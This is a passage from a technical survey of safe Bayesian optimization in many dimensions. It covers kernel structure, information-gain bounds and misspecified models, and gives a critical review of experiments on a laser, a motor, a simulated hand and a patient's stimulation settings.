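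The power can be high. For example, when T/λ = 1,000, N must be 15 to cover the corners well enough. At a random point, however, the mean degree is about 2, and terms up to degree 3 cover 86 percent of the variance. There are 286 such terms for ten inputs and about 177,000 for a hundred. If the lengthscale were fixed at 0.5, a hundred inputs would need terms up to about degree 39 for the same coverage, which is more than 10^34 terms.

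Even with the scaling, a small number of trials may still be nearly independent. As d grows, the correlation between any two of 1,000 random points approaches 0.135, and with λ = 1 their gain approaches 314, about nine tenths of the cap. With so few trials, the longer lengthscales help a learner mainly if the function is even flatter than they suggest and the fitted lengthscales grow further. Fitting the lengthscales is a problem for safe exploration, because the confidence theorems assume that the kernel stays fixed while the data arrive.

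With B held fixed, longer lengthscales exclude functions with steep drops, which matter most for safety. Under the SE kernel, a function with norm B has a slope of at most B/l, which falls from 2B at six gains to 0.49B at a hundred. A margin that drops from 1 to −1 over half the range of a single gain must have a norm of at least 2.25 with six gains and at least 8.2 with a hundred. The norms of very flat functions shrink as the lengthscale grows, so the new class also contains some functions that the old one excluded.

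### Coordinates of decreasing importance

Often a few gains matter a lot and the rest only a little. An engineer can express this by giving each coordinate its own lengthscale, longer for less important coordinates. *Rate of Convergence and Tractability of the Radial Function Approximation Problem* (2010) studies how fast the average error can fall with the number of measurements n if the constant may not depend on d. A measurement here can be any linear quantity, such as a function value or an integral.

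For equal lengthscales, the best possible rate is n^(−1/2). If the inverse lengthscale of coordinate j falls as j^(−ω), the rate improves to roughly n^(−max(1/2, ω)). Rates are somewhat worse with function values alone. A follow-up, *Tractability of the function approximation problem in terms of the kernel's shape* (2014), adds a second parameter for each coordinate, which sets the scale of the kernel's variation along that coordinate.

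The norm bound gives a rate of n^(−1/2) in every dimension, even with equal lengthscales. The kernel's eigenvalues sum to 1, so the n-th largest is at most 1/n, and after the n best measurements a function of norm B has a root mean square error of at most B/√n. This is consistent with the exponential counts from earlier because, with B fixed, high-dimensional functions are small on average. In the solvable example with ten inputs, the largest eigenvalue is 2^(−10), so predicting zero everywhere already has a root mean square error of at most B/32. The function may still have a dip of depth B in one small region, so a small average error does not guarantee that any particular setting is safe.

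Unequal lengthscales bring a real reduction in the number of directions. In the solvable example, suppose the lengthscales are 0.71, 1.5, 2.5, 3.75 and so on, up to 32 for the tenth coordinate, following the rule (1 − 2^(−j))·2^(j/2). Eigenvalues are then about 0.29·2^(−n), where

n = k₁ + 2k₂ + 3k₃ + … + dk_d.

The number of eigenvalues for each n is the number of ways to write n as a sum of whole numbers no larger than d. With T/λ = 2^20, as before, ten inputs give only 1,477 directions at or above the noise, compared with 184,756 under equal lengthscales of 0.71. Adding more inputs never raises the total above 1,597.

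This assumption requires the slope along the tenth coordinate to be at most B/32, compared with 1.4B along the first. The engineer also has to know the gains' order of importance in advance. If the tenth gain matters as much as the first, the model will treat a large change in it as harmless.

### Monotonicity in one variable

In a drug trial, a higher dose usually means a higher risk, whatever the other treatment settings. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2023) assumes that the safety function is monotone in one such variable s, which in the terms used here means that the margin never rises as s increases. For each choice x of the other inputs, the safe values of s therefore form an interval that starts at the lowest value.

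If the lowest value of s is safe for every x, the learner can reach the whole safe region by lowering s, changing x, and raising s again, so no unsafe gap can cut off part of the region. Certifying one pair (s, x) as safe also certifies every lower value of s at the same x. The learner doesn't need SafeOpt's search for expanders, because raising s always moves it toward the safe boundary. Losalka and Scarlett prove that their algorithm approximately finds the entire boundary. Their second paper, *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024), uses separate functions for performance and safety and requires only the safety function to be monotone. The total regret then grows more slowly than the number of trials.

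Monotonicity does not change the kernel or the confidence intervals, and the regret bounds in both papers still contain γ_T. The hidden-bump argument suggests why the dependence on dimension remains. A margin of the form a − s − h(x) is monotone in s, but h can have a bump anywhere in the other d − 1 coordinates. For the quadrotor lattice with six gains, monotonicity in one gain reduces the number of places where a bump could be from 15,625 to 3,125. Monotonicity determines which parts of the safe region a learner can reach, but the number of evaluations needed to map the boundary still grows exponentially with the number of remaining coordinates.

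A quadrotor violates the assumption if its gain is treated as the monotone variable. With zero gain it doesn't correct its position and drifts into an obstacle. It is safe with moderate gain but oscillates with high gain. A learner that had certified a moderate gain would wrongly infer that zero gain is safe too.

### Comparing the bounds

The third column of the table evaluates each rate at d = 10 and T = 1,000, using natural logarithms and omitting all constants, so the values are orders, not estimates of γ_T. The last column gives an upper bound on the average gain in the solvable example with normally distributed inputs and λ = 1. The example's basic lengthscale is 0.71, and each sum is scaled so that k(x, x) = 1.

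| Assumption | Order of γ_T | Order without constants, d = 10, T = 1,000 | Average gain at most, solvable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE kernel, no further structure | (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d | 2.4 million | 347 (the cap) |
| Linear | d log T | 69 | 23 |
| Sum of one-coordinate SE parts | d(log T)² | 477 | 77 |
| Sum of SE parts for all pairs | d²(log T)³ | 33,000 | 294 |
| SE in two known directions | (log T)³ | 330 | 52 |
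| SE, lengthscale growing as √d | as in the first row for fixed d | 2.4 million | 174 |
| SE, decreasing importance | no simple formula | – | 80 |
| Matérn with ν = d | T^(1/3) | 10 | – |

The two numerical columns sometimes disagree. The longer lengthscale halves the average gain but changes only constants, so the order is the same as without structure. The Matérn kernel has the smallest order, but the omitted constant may be very large. The bound for the model with all pairs is already close to the cap at 1,000 trials, so this model may reduce the gain little even though its growth is polynomial. Strong assumptions lower the average gain the most. A linear model, two known directions, one-coordinate parts and rapidly decreasing importance each keep it below a quarter of the cap.

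If the two directions are unknown, the figure of 330 doesn't account for the evaluations needed to find them. Djolonga and colleagues' formula gives 800 evaluations for this, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which would use up most of the 1,000 trials.

### When the assumption is wrong

Take two gains that each range from 0 to 1, with a lengthscale of 1. The true margin is

g(x) = 1 − 0.4x₁ − 0.4x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂.

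The engineer uses a sum of one-coordinate SE kernels, which leaves out the interaction. She measures the settings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) a hundred times each, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. All three are safe, with margins of 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Any additive function with these values equals 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 at (1, 1), so the three averages determine the margin there almost exactly. With λ = 0.01, its posterior standard deviation is only 0.017.

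For δ = 0.01, the multiplier computed from these trials is B + 5.9. If the averages match the true values, the lower bound at (1, 1) is positive for any B up to 5.6, and fitting the measured values requires a norm of only about 1.1. The learner therefore certifies (1, 1), although the true margin there is −0.3. Its 300 trials don't reveal the error because the additive model fits them perfectly. With an ordinary two-dimensional SE kernel, the standard deviation at (1, 1) would be 0.63, and the learner would not certify the setting even with a multiplier of 2.

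Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, show how to widen the interval for a model that is only approximately right. Suppose some function with norm at most B lies within η of the true function at every input. (They write ε for this error.) Each measurement is then off by up to η, in addition to the noise. The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the measurements with weights z, so these errors can shift it by at most η√t‖z‖. Because √λ‖z‖ is at most σ_t(x), the shift is at most

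η √(t/λ) σ_t(x).

The multiplier thus has to increase by η√(t/λ), which grows with the number of trials t even though the error η stays the same size. The model's error has the same sign every time an input is measured, so it doesn't average out as noise does. For η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the increase is 5 after 100 trials and 50 after 10,000. The resulting correction to the confidence width is this increase times σ_t. If the learner measures an input repeatedly, σ_t falls there as fast as √t grows, and the correction settles at about η. The correction keeps growing at inputs the learner never measures, where σ_t may hardly fall.

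A safe learner also has to subtract η, because the interval covers the approximating function and the true margin may be up to η lower. In the example with two gains, the closest additive function differs from the true one by up to η = 0.125. After 300 trials, the correction at (1, 1) is 0.375. Subtracting both lowers the bound by 0.5, which is exactly how far the additive prediction is above the true margin, and the corrected interval does not certify (1, 1).

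The correction can also stop the search. By the earlier width bound, if the learner always measures the most uncertain candidate in a fixed set, the largest correction left after T trials is at most

η √(2γ_T/(λ ln(1 + 1/λ))).

With λ = 1 and a gain of 77, the correction is 15η, so an error of 0.05 could widen the interval by 0.75 on each side, leaving only 0.25 of a margin of 1. At the cap of 347, the correction is 32η. Structure that lowers the information gain therefore also reduces the correction for being slightly wrong, as long as η is small.

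Bogunovic and Krause study regret, where the consequences are milder. With the correction, the extra regret over T trials is of order ηT√γ_T, and they show that a loss of order ηT is unavoidable in general. They also give an algorithm that reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing η. It uses the uncorrected intervals, which may be invalid, so it may discard the best input. But it always keeps one that is nearly as good, so the mistake adds little regret. In safe exploration, a single trial at a wrongly certified setting can crash the robot, so the engineer needs to know η in advance.

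With an SE kernel in all d coordinates, increasing B can make η as small as desired, because the kernel can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if B is large enough. An additive kernel can limit how far increasing B reduces η. In the example, no additive function comes closer than 0.125 to the margin, whatever its norm.

The engineer can test for an interaction before assuming there is none. From the same 300 trials, the ordinary SE kernel with a multiplier of 2 certifies (½, 0), (0, ½) and the midpoint (½, ½). The true margins at the first two are both 0.8, so any additive function with these values has a margin of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 at the midpoint, while the true value is 0.475. About 20 measurements at each of the three settings would usually be enough to detect the difference. With ten gains, though, she would have to check 45 pairs and could still miss an interaction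 among three gains.

She can also use the structured model only to choose the next trial and certify that trial's safety under a weaker assumption, as LoSBO does with its Lipschitz constant. A false additive assumption would then waste trials without making any of them unsafe. But the learner would have to advance in steps set by the Lipschitz constant, and could no longer use trials that varied one gain at a time to infer that a distant setting is safe.

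## What experiments in many dimensions show

In theory, safe search gets harder with each added dimension, because each trial gives less information about the others and certifies a smaller share of the domain as safe. Yet researchers have reported safe searches over six motor gains, dozens of laser settings and thousands of parameters of a simulated hand. These results can fit the theory if the functions had a simple structure, the search stayed local, or the algorithms used weaker safety certificates than the theorems require.

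### Searching one line at a time

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) presents SafeLineBO, which avoids a grid over all coordinates. The algorithm runs SafeOpt on a line through the best setting found so far, then repeats with a new line. The line's direction can be random, parallel to a coordinate axis, or an estimate of the direction of steepest ascent. On a line the certified set is an interval, and only its two ends can be expanders.

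Each line is a problem with one input, so its information gain stays small. But the main version of the algorithm fits one Gaussian process to the data from all lines. A valid adaptive multiplier for that model must account for the combined information gain from all lines, which can be much larger. Fitting a separate model to each line would avoid this but would discard the measurements from earlier lines.

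The number of lines needed depends heavily on how many directions matter. If the function varies along m directions, Kirschner and colleagues bound the error after K random lines by a term of order K^(−2/(m−1)), plus the accuracy of the search on each line. Halving that term takes 5.7 times as many lines for m = 6, 23 times as many for m = 10 and about 740,000 times as many for m = 40. The bound is much better near a peak, where the error with the SE kernel is polynomial in d, of order d^(3/2)√(log T/T) after T trials. A good result with 40 parameters therefore suggests that the search climbed a nearby peak or that few directions mattered.

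For a line search to be safe, the line from the current setting to a better one must also stay inside the safe region. Kirschner and colleagues note that SafeOpt can solve problems with a U-shaped safe region where line searches fail.

### When the best setting is also the safest

Kirschner and colleagues tested SafeLineBO on standard functions of two, six and ten variables, with 100 runs each and noise of standard deviation 0.2. They compared it with SafeOpt in two dimensions and with SwarmSafeOpt, a variant that replaces SafeOpt's grid with a moving swarm of candidate points, in six and ten. SafeLineBO got closer to the best value than either.

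In these tests the safety margin is the performance minus a threshold. Improving performance therefore also increases the safety margin, and the learner never has to locate the boundary of the safe region. The ten-dimensional function, exp(−4‖x‖²) after a change of sign, is a single bump whose safe region is a ball. It has norm 1 in any dimension under an SE kernel with lengthscale 0.35. The test therefore leaves out the large norms and winding safe paths that can make high-dimensional problems hard.

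Bottero and colleagues show how much the choice of safety function matters. They drew 50 examples of random functions of two variables from a Gaussian process with an SE kernel and gave each algorithm 100 trials. A rule that searched only for the best setting, and not for ways to expand the certified set, did about as well as SafeOpt when one function served as both performance and safety margin. It did very poorly when the two functions were independent. Good results on a benchmark with a single function are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can expand its certified set.

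*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* tested its additive-kernel method, SafeCtrlBO, on the same three standard functions, again with the threshold on performance. Each run had 150 trials in two dimensions and 200 in six and ten. The first 15 or 50 trials were used for expansion and the rest for optimization. SafeCtrlBO gave competitive results, while SafeLineBO did less well than in its original tests, which had used 400 to 1,000 trials.

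None of the safe methods tried an unsafe input in 100 runs on each function. This is good evidence that their models suited these functions. An additive method without safety constraints tried unsafe inputs in 7 percent of its trials in two dimensions, 19 percent in six and 63 percent in ten. However, the experimenters chose the kernel settings of SafeCtrlBO and the swarm methods by hand for functions whose formulas they knew, and an engineer with a new machine wouldn't know the formula.

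The ten-dimensional test is demanding because a random safe starting point usually lies near the safety boundary. With the threshold at 0.1, the safe ball has a radius of 0.76, and half its volume lies in the outermost 7 percent of that radius. A starting point drawn uniformly from the ball typically has a margin of only about 0.035 above the threshold. Under a unit-variance SE kernel with lengthscale 0.35 and a multiplier of 2, even an exact measurement there would certify safety only within a distance of 0.006. SafeCtrlBO still improved in both stages of its runs, so its hand-set model probably allowed much larger steps.

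Bottero and colleagues also tested their information-based rule in four and six dimensions, restricting each round to a random line. The learner starts at the origin and has to reach one of two distant peaks, with more measurement noise on one side than on the other. Over 30 runs, their rule got closer to the best value than a SafeOpt-like rule that ignores differences in noise, which shows the benefit of choosing measurements well. The same function again serves as performance and margin. As printed, it is at least 0.2 everywhere, so with their usual threshold of zero, no trial could be unsafe, and the experiment cannot test whether the certificates are valid. It does test expansion, because the learner has to certify a path to a peak before it can go there.

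### A laser with up to 40 settings

Kirschner and colleagues also tuned the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which produces short X-ray pulses. Experts on the machine selected between 5 and 40 parameters to adjust. Each measurement averaged ten pulses at 25 pulses per second, so hundreds of trials were practical. The safe version kept the pulse energy above its required minimum. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the search had found a better setting than the experts' previous one.

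This is the best-known success of safe optimization in many dimensions, but the evidence for safety at 40 parameters is weak. The only 40-parameter run is captioned LineBO, the version without safety constraints, and the paper doesn't give the number of parameters in the safe run. The constraint was again a minimum on the quantity being optimized, because the electron-loss monitors were unavailable. Some parameters also duplicate each other's effects, so the pulse energy depends on fewer than 40 independent directions.

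The laser search estimated the steepest direction by taking small steps around the current setting. The published pseudocode for this stage does not check whether those steps stay within the certified set. The safe run therefore shows that the whole procedure worked on this machine, but not that every trial was certified safe.

### Six gains on a real motor

The hardware test of SafeCtrlBO is closer to a practical engineering problem. It tuned six gains of an electric motor's controllers, with separate limits on performance, steady-state error and the size of the control signal. Each method had five runs of 100 trials. The initial controller scored 11.7. The best controller found by SafeCtrlBO scored 28.8, compared with 21.4 for SwarmSafeOpt and 23.7 for a swarm method that expands the safe set first and optimizes later. Both swarm methods improved on the initial controller, which shows that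 a safe search over six gains can make progress without a grid or an additive kernel.

The certificates were less successful. SafeCtrlBO and SwarmSafeOpt each produced 39 threshold violations in 500 trials, and the other swarm method produced 61. The line methods had between one and five violations, but they could handle only the performance limit. According to the paper, most of SafeCtrlBO's violations involved performance and the rest steady-state error, neither of which endangered the motor. They still count as certificate failures because the algorithm had classified those settings as acceptable. Thirty-nine violations in five runs is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that covers a whole run with high probability. The paper suggests that different kernel settings or a smoother performance function would reduce the number but would require more trials.

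The motor test also does not show the benefit of a purely additive kernel, because SafeCtrlBO summed the products of every group of one to six coordinates. With equal weights, the one-coordinate parts contribute only 6 of 63 units of prior variance. The sum also contains the ordinary six-dimensional SE kernel, and adding kernels cannot lower the information gain, so the exponent of log T is still 7. The convergence proof instead assumes a gain of order d log T, the rate for a linear kernel.

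The number of trials required by the paper's theorem on expansion also remains exponential in dimension. It is of order (β√d/ε)^d because the proof covers the domain with small boxes. For six gains, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 14 billion trials, ignoring constant factors. The good controllers found in 100 trials show that a useful search can end long before full exploration, so they neither confirm nor refute this count.

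### A thousand inputs, forty of them relevant

Wei and colleagues designed HdSafeBO for hundreds or thousands of parameters. It compresses the inputs to fewer coordinates, searches a box around the best safe setting found so far, and resizes the box according to how successful the search is. It accepts a candidate if the upper confidence bound on the safety margin is above the threshold, whereas SafeOpt requires the lower bound to be above it.

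The synthetic test of HdSafeBO used separate random functions for performance and safety, drawn from Matérn kernels with a lengthscale of 0.05. The functions depended on 40 of the 1,000 inputs. HdSafeBO compressed the 1,000 inputs to 50 dimensions by principal component analysis. Each run started with 200 points and added 300 trials. Over 100 runs, 81 percent of HdSafeBO's choices were safe, compared with 77 or 78 percent for five other methods.

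Random guessing would have matched the other methods, which had learned almost nothing about untried inputs. The threshold was −0.75, which a standard normal value exceeds with probability 77.3 percent. The other methods' total shortfall below the threshold was 36.6 to 39.6, while 300 random draws would give 39.4 on average. Their best performance values, between 2.7 and 3.07, were also close to the 2.96 expected for the best of the safe points among 500 random ones.

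This agrees with the first step of the theory. If each of the 40 variables ranges over a unit interval, two random points are typically about 52 lengthscales apart, and the function's values at them are practically independent. HdSafeBO reached a performance value of 3.96 and a total shortfall of 27.4. Its local box may explain these results, because it keeps trials close enough together that the outcome of one still helps predict the outcome of another.

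Wei and colleagues also tried SafeOpt on this problem, but its safe region did not grow beyond the initial points. This could happen even without a growing multiplier. With a constant multiplier of 2, an exact measurement one prior standard deviation above zero would certify points as safe only within a distance of 0.03 to 0.04 (for ν = 3/2 or 5/2), which is too short to reach another candidate in a sparse set. The test doesn't vary the dimension, so it cannot confirm their rule of thumb about ten parameters.

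### What HdSafeBO certifies

HdSafeBO's safety guarantee is far weaker than its safety record in experiments. With its constant multiplier of 2, the method can accept a candidate whose mean is two standard deviations below the threshold, and the safety proposition then guarantees only a 2.3 percent probability that the trial is safe. Guaranteeing more than 50 percent would require using the lower confidence bound to accept candidates. The guarantee also assumes the kernel is known, but the method refits it after each batch of trials.

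In a larger test, the algorithm tuned a controller with 3,575 parameters for a simulated hand with 55 muscles, which had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. Wei and colleagues first trained another controller for 150,000 time steps, recorded its muscle activity, and used the recordings to reduce the 55 muscles to five patterns of combined muscle activity, which left 325 parameters. HdSafeBO then found better controllers with fewer unsafe trials than the competing methods, which made no progress when searching over all 3,575 parameters.

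The safety limit was the bottle's average landing speed under random control, so even a random search would often have satisfied it. Changing the multiplier from 0 to 16 made little difference to the results, although 16 rules out hardly any candidates. The confidence interval therefore contributed little to safety in this test. Removing the local search worsened performance and safety, which again suggests that staying near good settings accounted for much of both.

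HdSafeBO also chose electrical stimulation settings for a paralysed patient. Clinicians supplied 132 initial trials and restricted the allowed electrode configurations, and a neural network compressed the settings to 16 coordinates. HdSafeBO recommended 441 of the next 504 trials, and the patient or therapists rated three of its recommendations unsafe. Those three caused large leg movements but no injury or pain. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. The experiment does not show how much of the safety came from the restricted search space and the initial data.

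### What a few hundred trials can reveal

The table lists the settings that matter for comparing these tests with the theory. A dash marks a setting missing from the test's description.

| Test | Input coordinates | Trials per run | Candidates | Multiplier | Kernel settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLineBO, standard functions | 2, 6, 10 | 400 to 1,000 | Grid on a line | – | Chosen by hand |
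| SafeCtrlBO, standard functions | 2, 6, 10 | 150 or 200 | Edge of the certified set, then all of it | – | Chosen by hand |
| SafeCtrlBO, motor | 6 | 100 | As above | – | Set for each gain |
| Bottero and colleagues, random functions | 2 | 100 | Continuous | – | – |
| HdSafeBO, random functions | 1,000, of which 40 matter | 300 | Points in a local box | 2, on the upper bound | Refitted during the run |

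None of these descriptions gives a multiplier computed from information gain, and in practice the multiplier is usually a constant. An experiment with a constant multiplier can show whether distant trials are informative and how far a certificate extends, but not whether the growth of the theoretical multiplier stops expansion.

A test of 200 trials would hardly show the multiplier growing with dimension. With noise of size 0.2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the noise term in the adaptive multiplier after 200 trials is about 1.5 for two inputs in the earlier solvable example, and at most 2.4 in any dimension. After 10,000 trials, the two values are 3.2 and 16.7. Setting λ to the noise variance makes the terms after 200 trials much larger, about 14 and 26, but their ratio is still below two. A benchmark therefore needs thousands of trials to separate dimension's effect on the multiplier from its effect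 on the certified distance.

Most of these tests also report performance and safety violations rather than the size of the certified set. Bottero and colleagues did compare the certified set with the true safe set, but for a pendulum controller with only two gains. The algorithm eventually certified nearly all of the true safe set.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A more decisive simulation would use a safety function with a known norm, built as a weighted sum of kernel functions, and a separate performance function. It would vary the number of relevant coordinates, say 2, 4, 8 and 16, while keeping the lengthscale, norm bound and noise fixed. Because the volume of the certified region is hard to measure in many dimensions, the experimenter could instead follow random directions from the starting point and record what fraction of the safe distance the algorithm has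 certified in each. In the table, "reach" is the average of these fractions.

| Possible explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates are too sparse | Search between the grid points with the same kernel and multiplier | The reach starts growing again |
| The multiplier grows too much | Recompute the certified set with the multiplier from an early round | The reach increases, and by more after 10,000 trials than after 200 |
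| Each trial certifies too short a distance | Keep the multiplier constant and search continuously | The reach still falls as relevant coordinates are added |
| Hidden structure explains success | Keep four relevant directions but increase the total number of coordinates to 40 | Results stay close to those for four coordinates |
| Local search explains success | Put the best setting near the edge of the safe region, beyond a bend | Methods that succeeded by climbing no longer find it |

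The test for hidden structure needs a random rotation of the inputs, because otherwise a method that searches along coordinate axes could find the relevant axes too easily. It should also compare a kernel with fixed lengthscales to one that adapts them. If only the adaptive kernel succeeds, the benefit comes from learning which directions matter. The experimenter can then check whether the certificates remain valid while the kernel changes.
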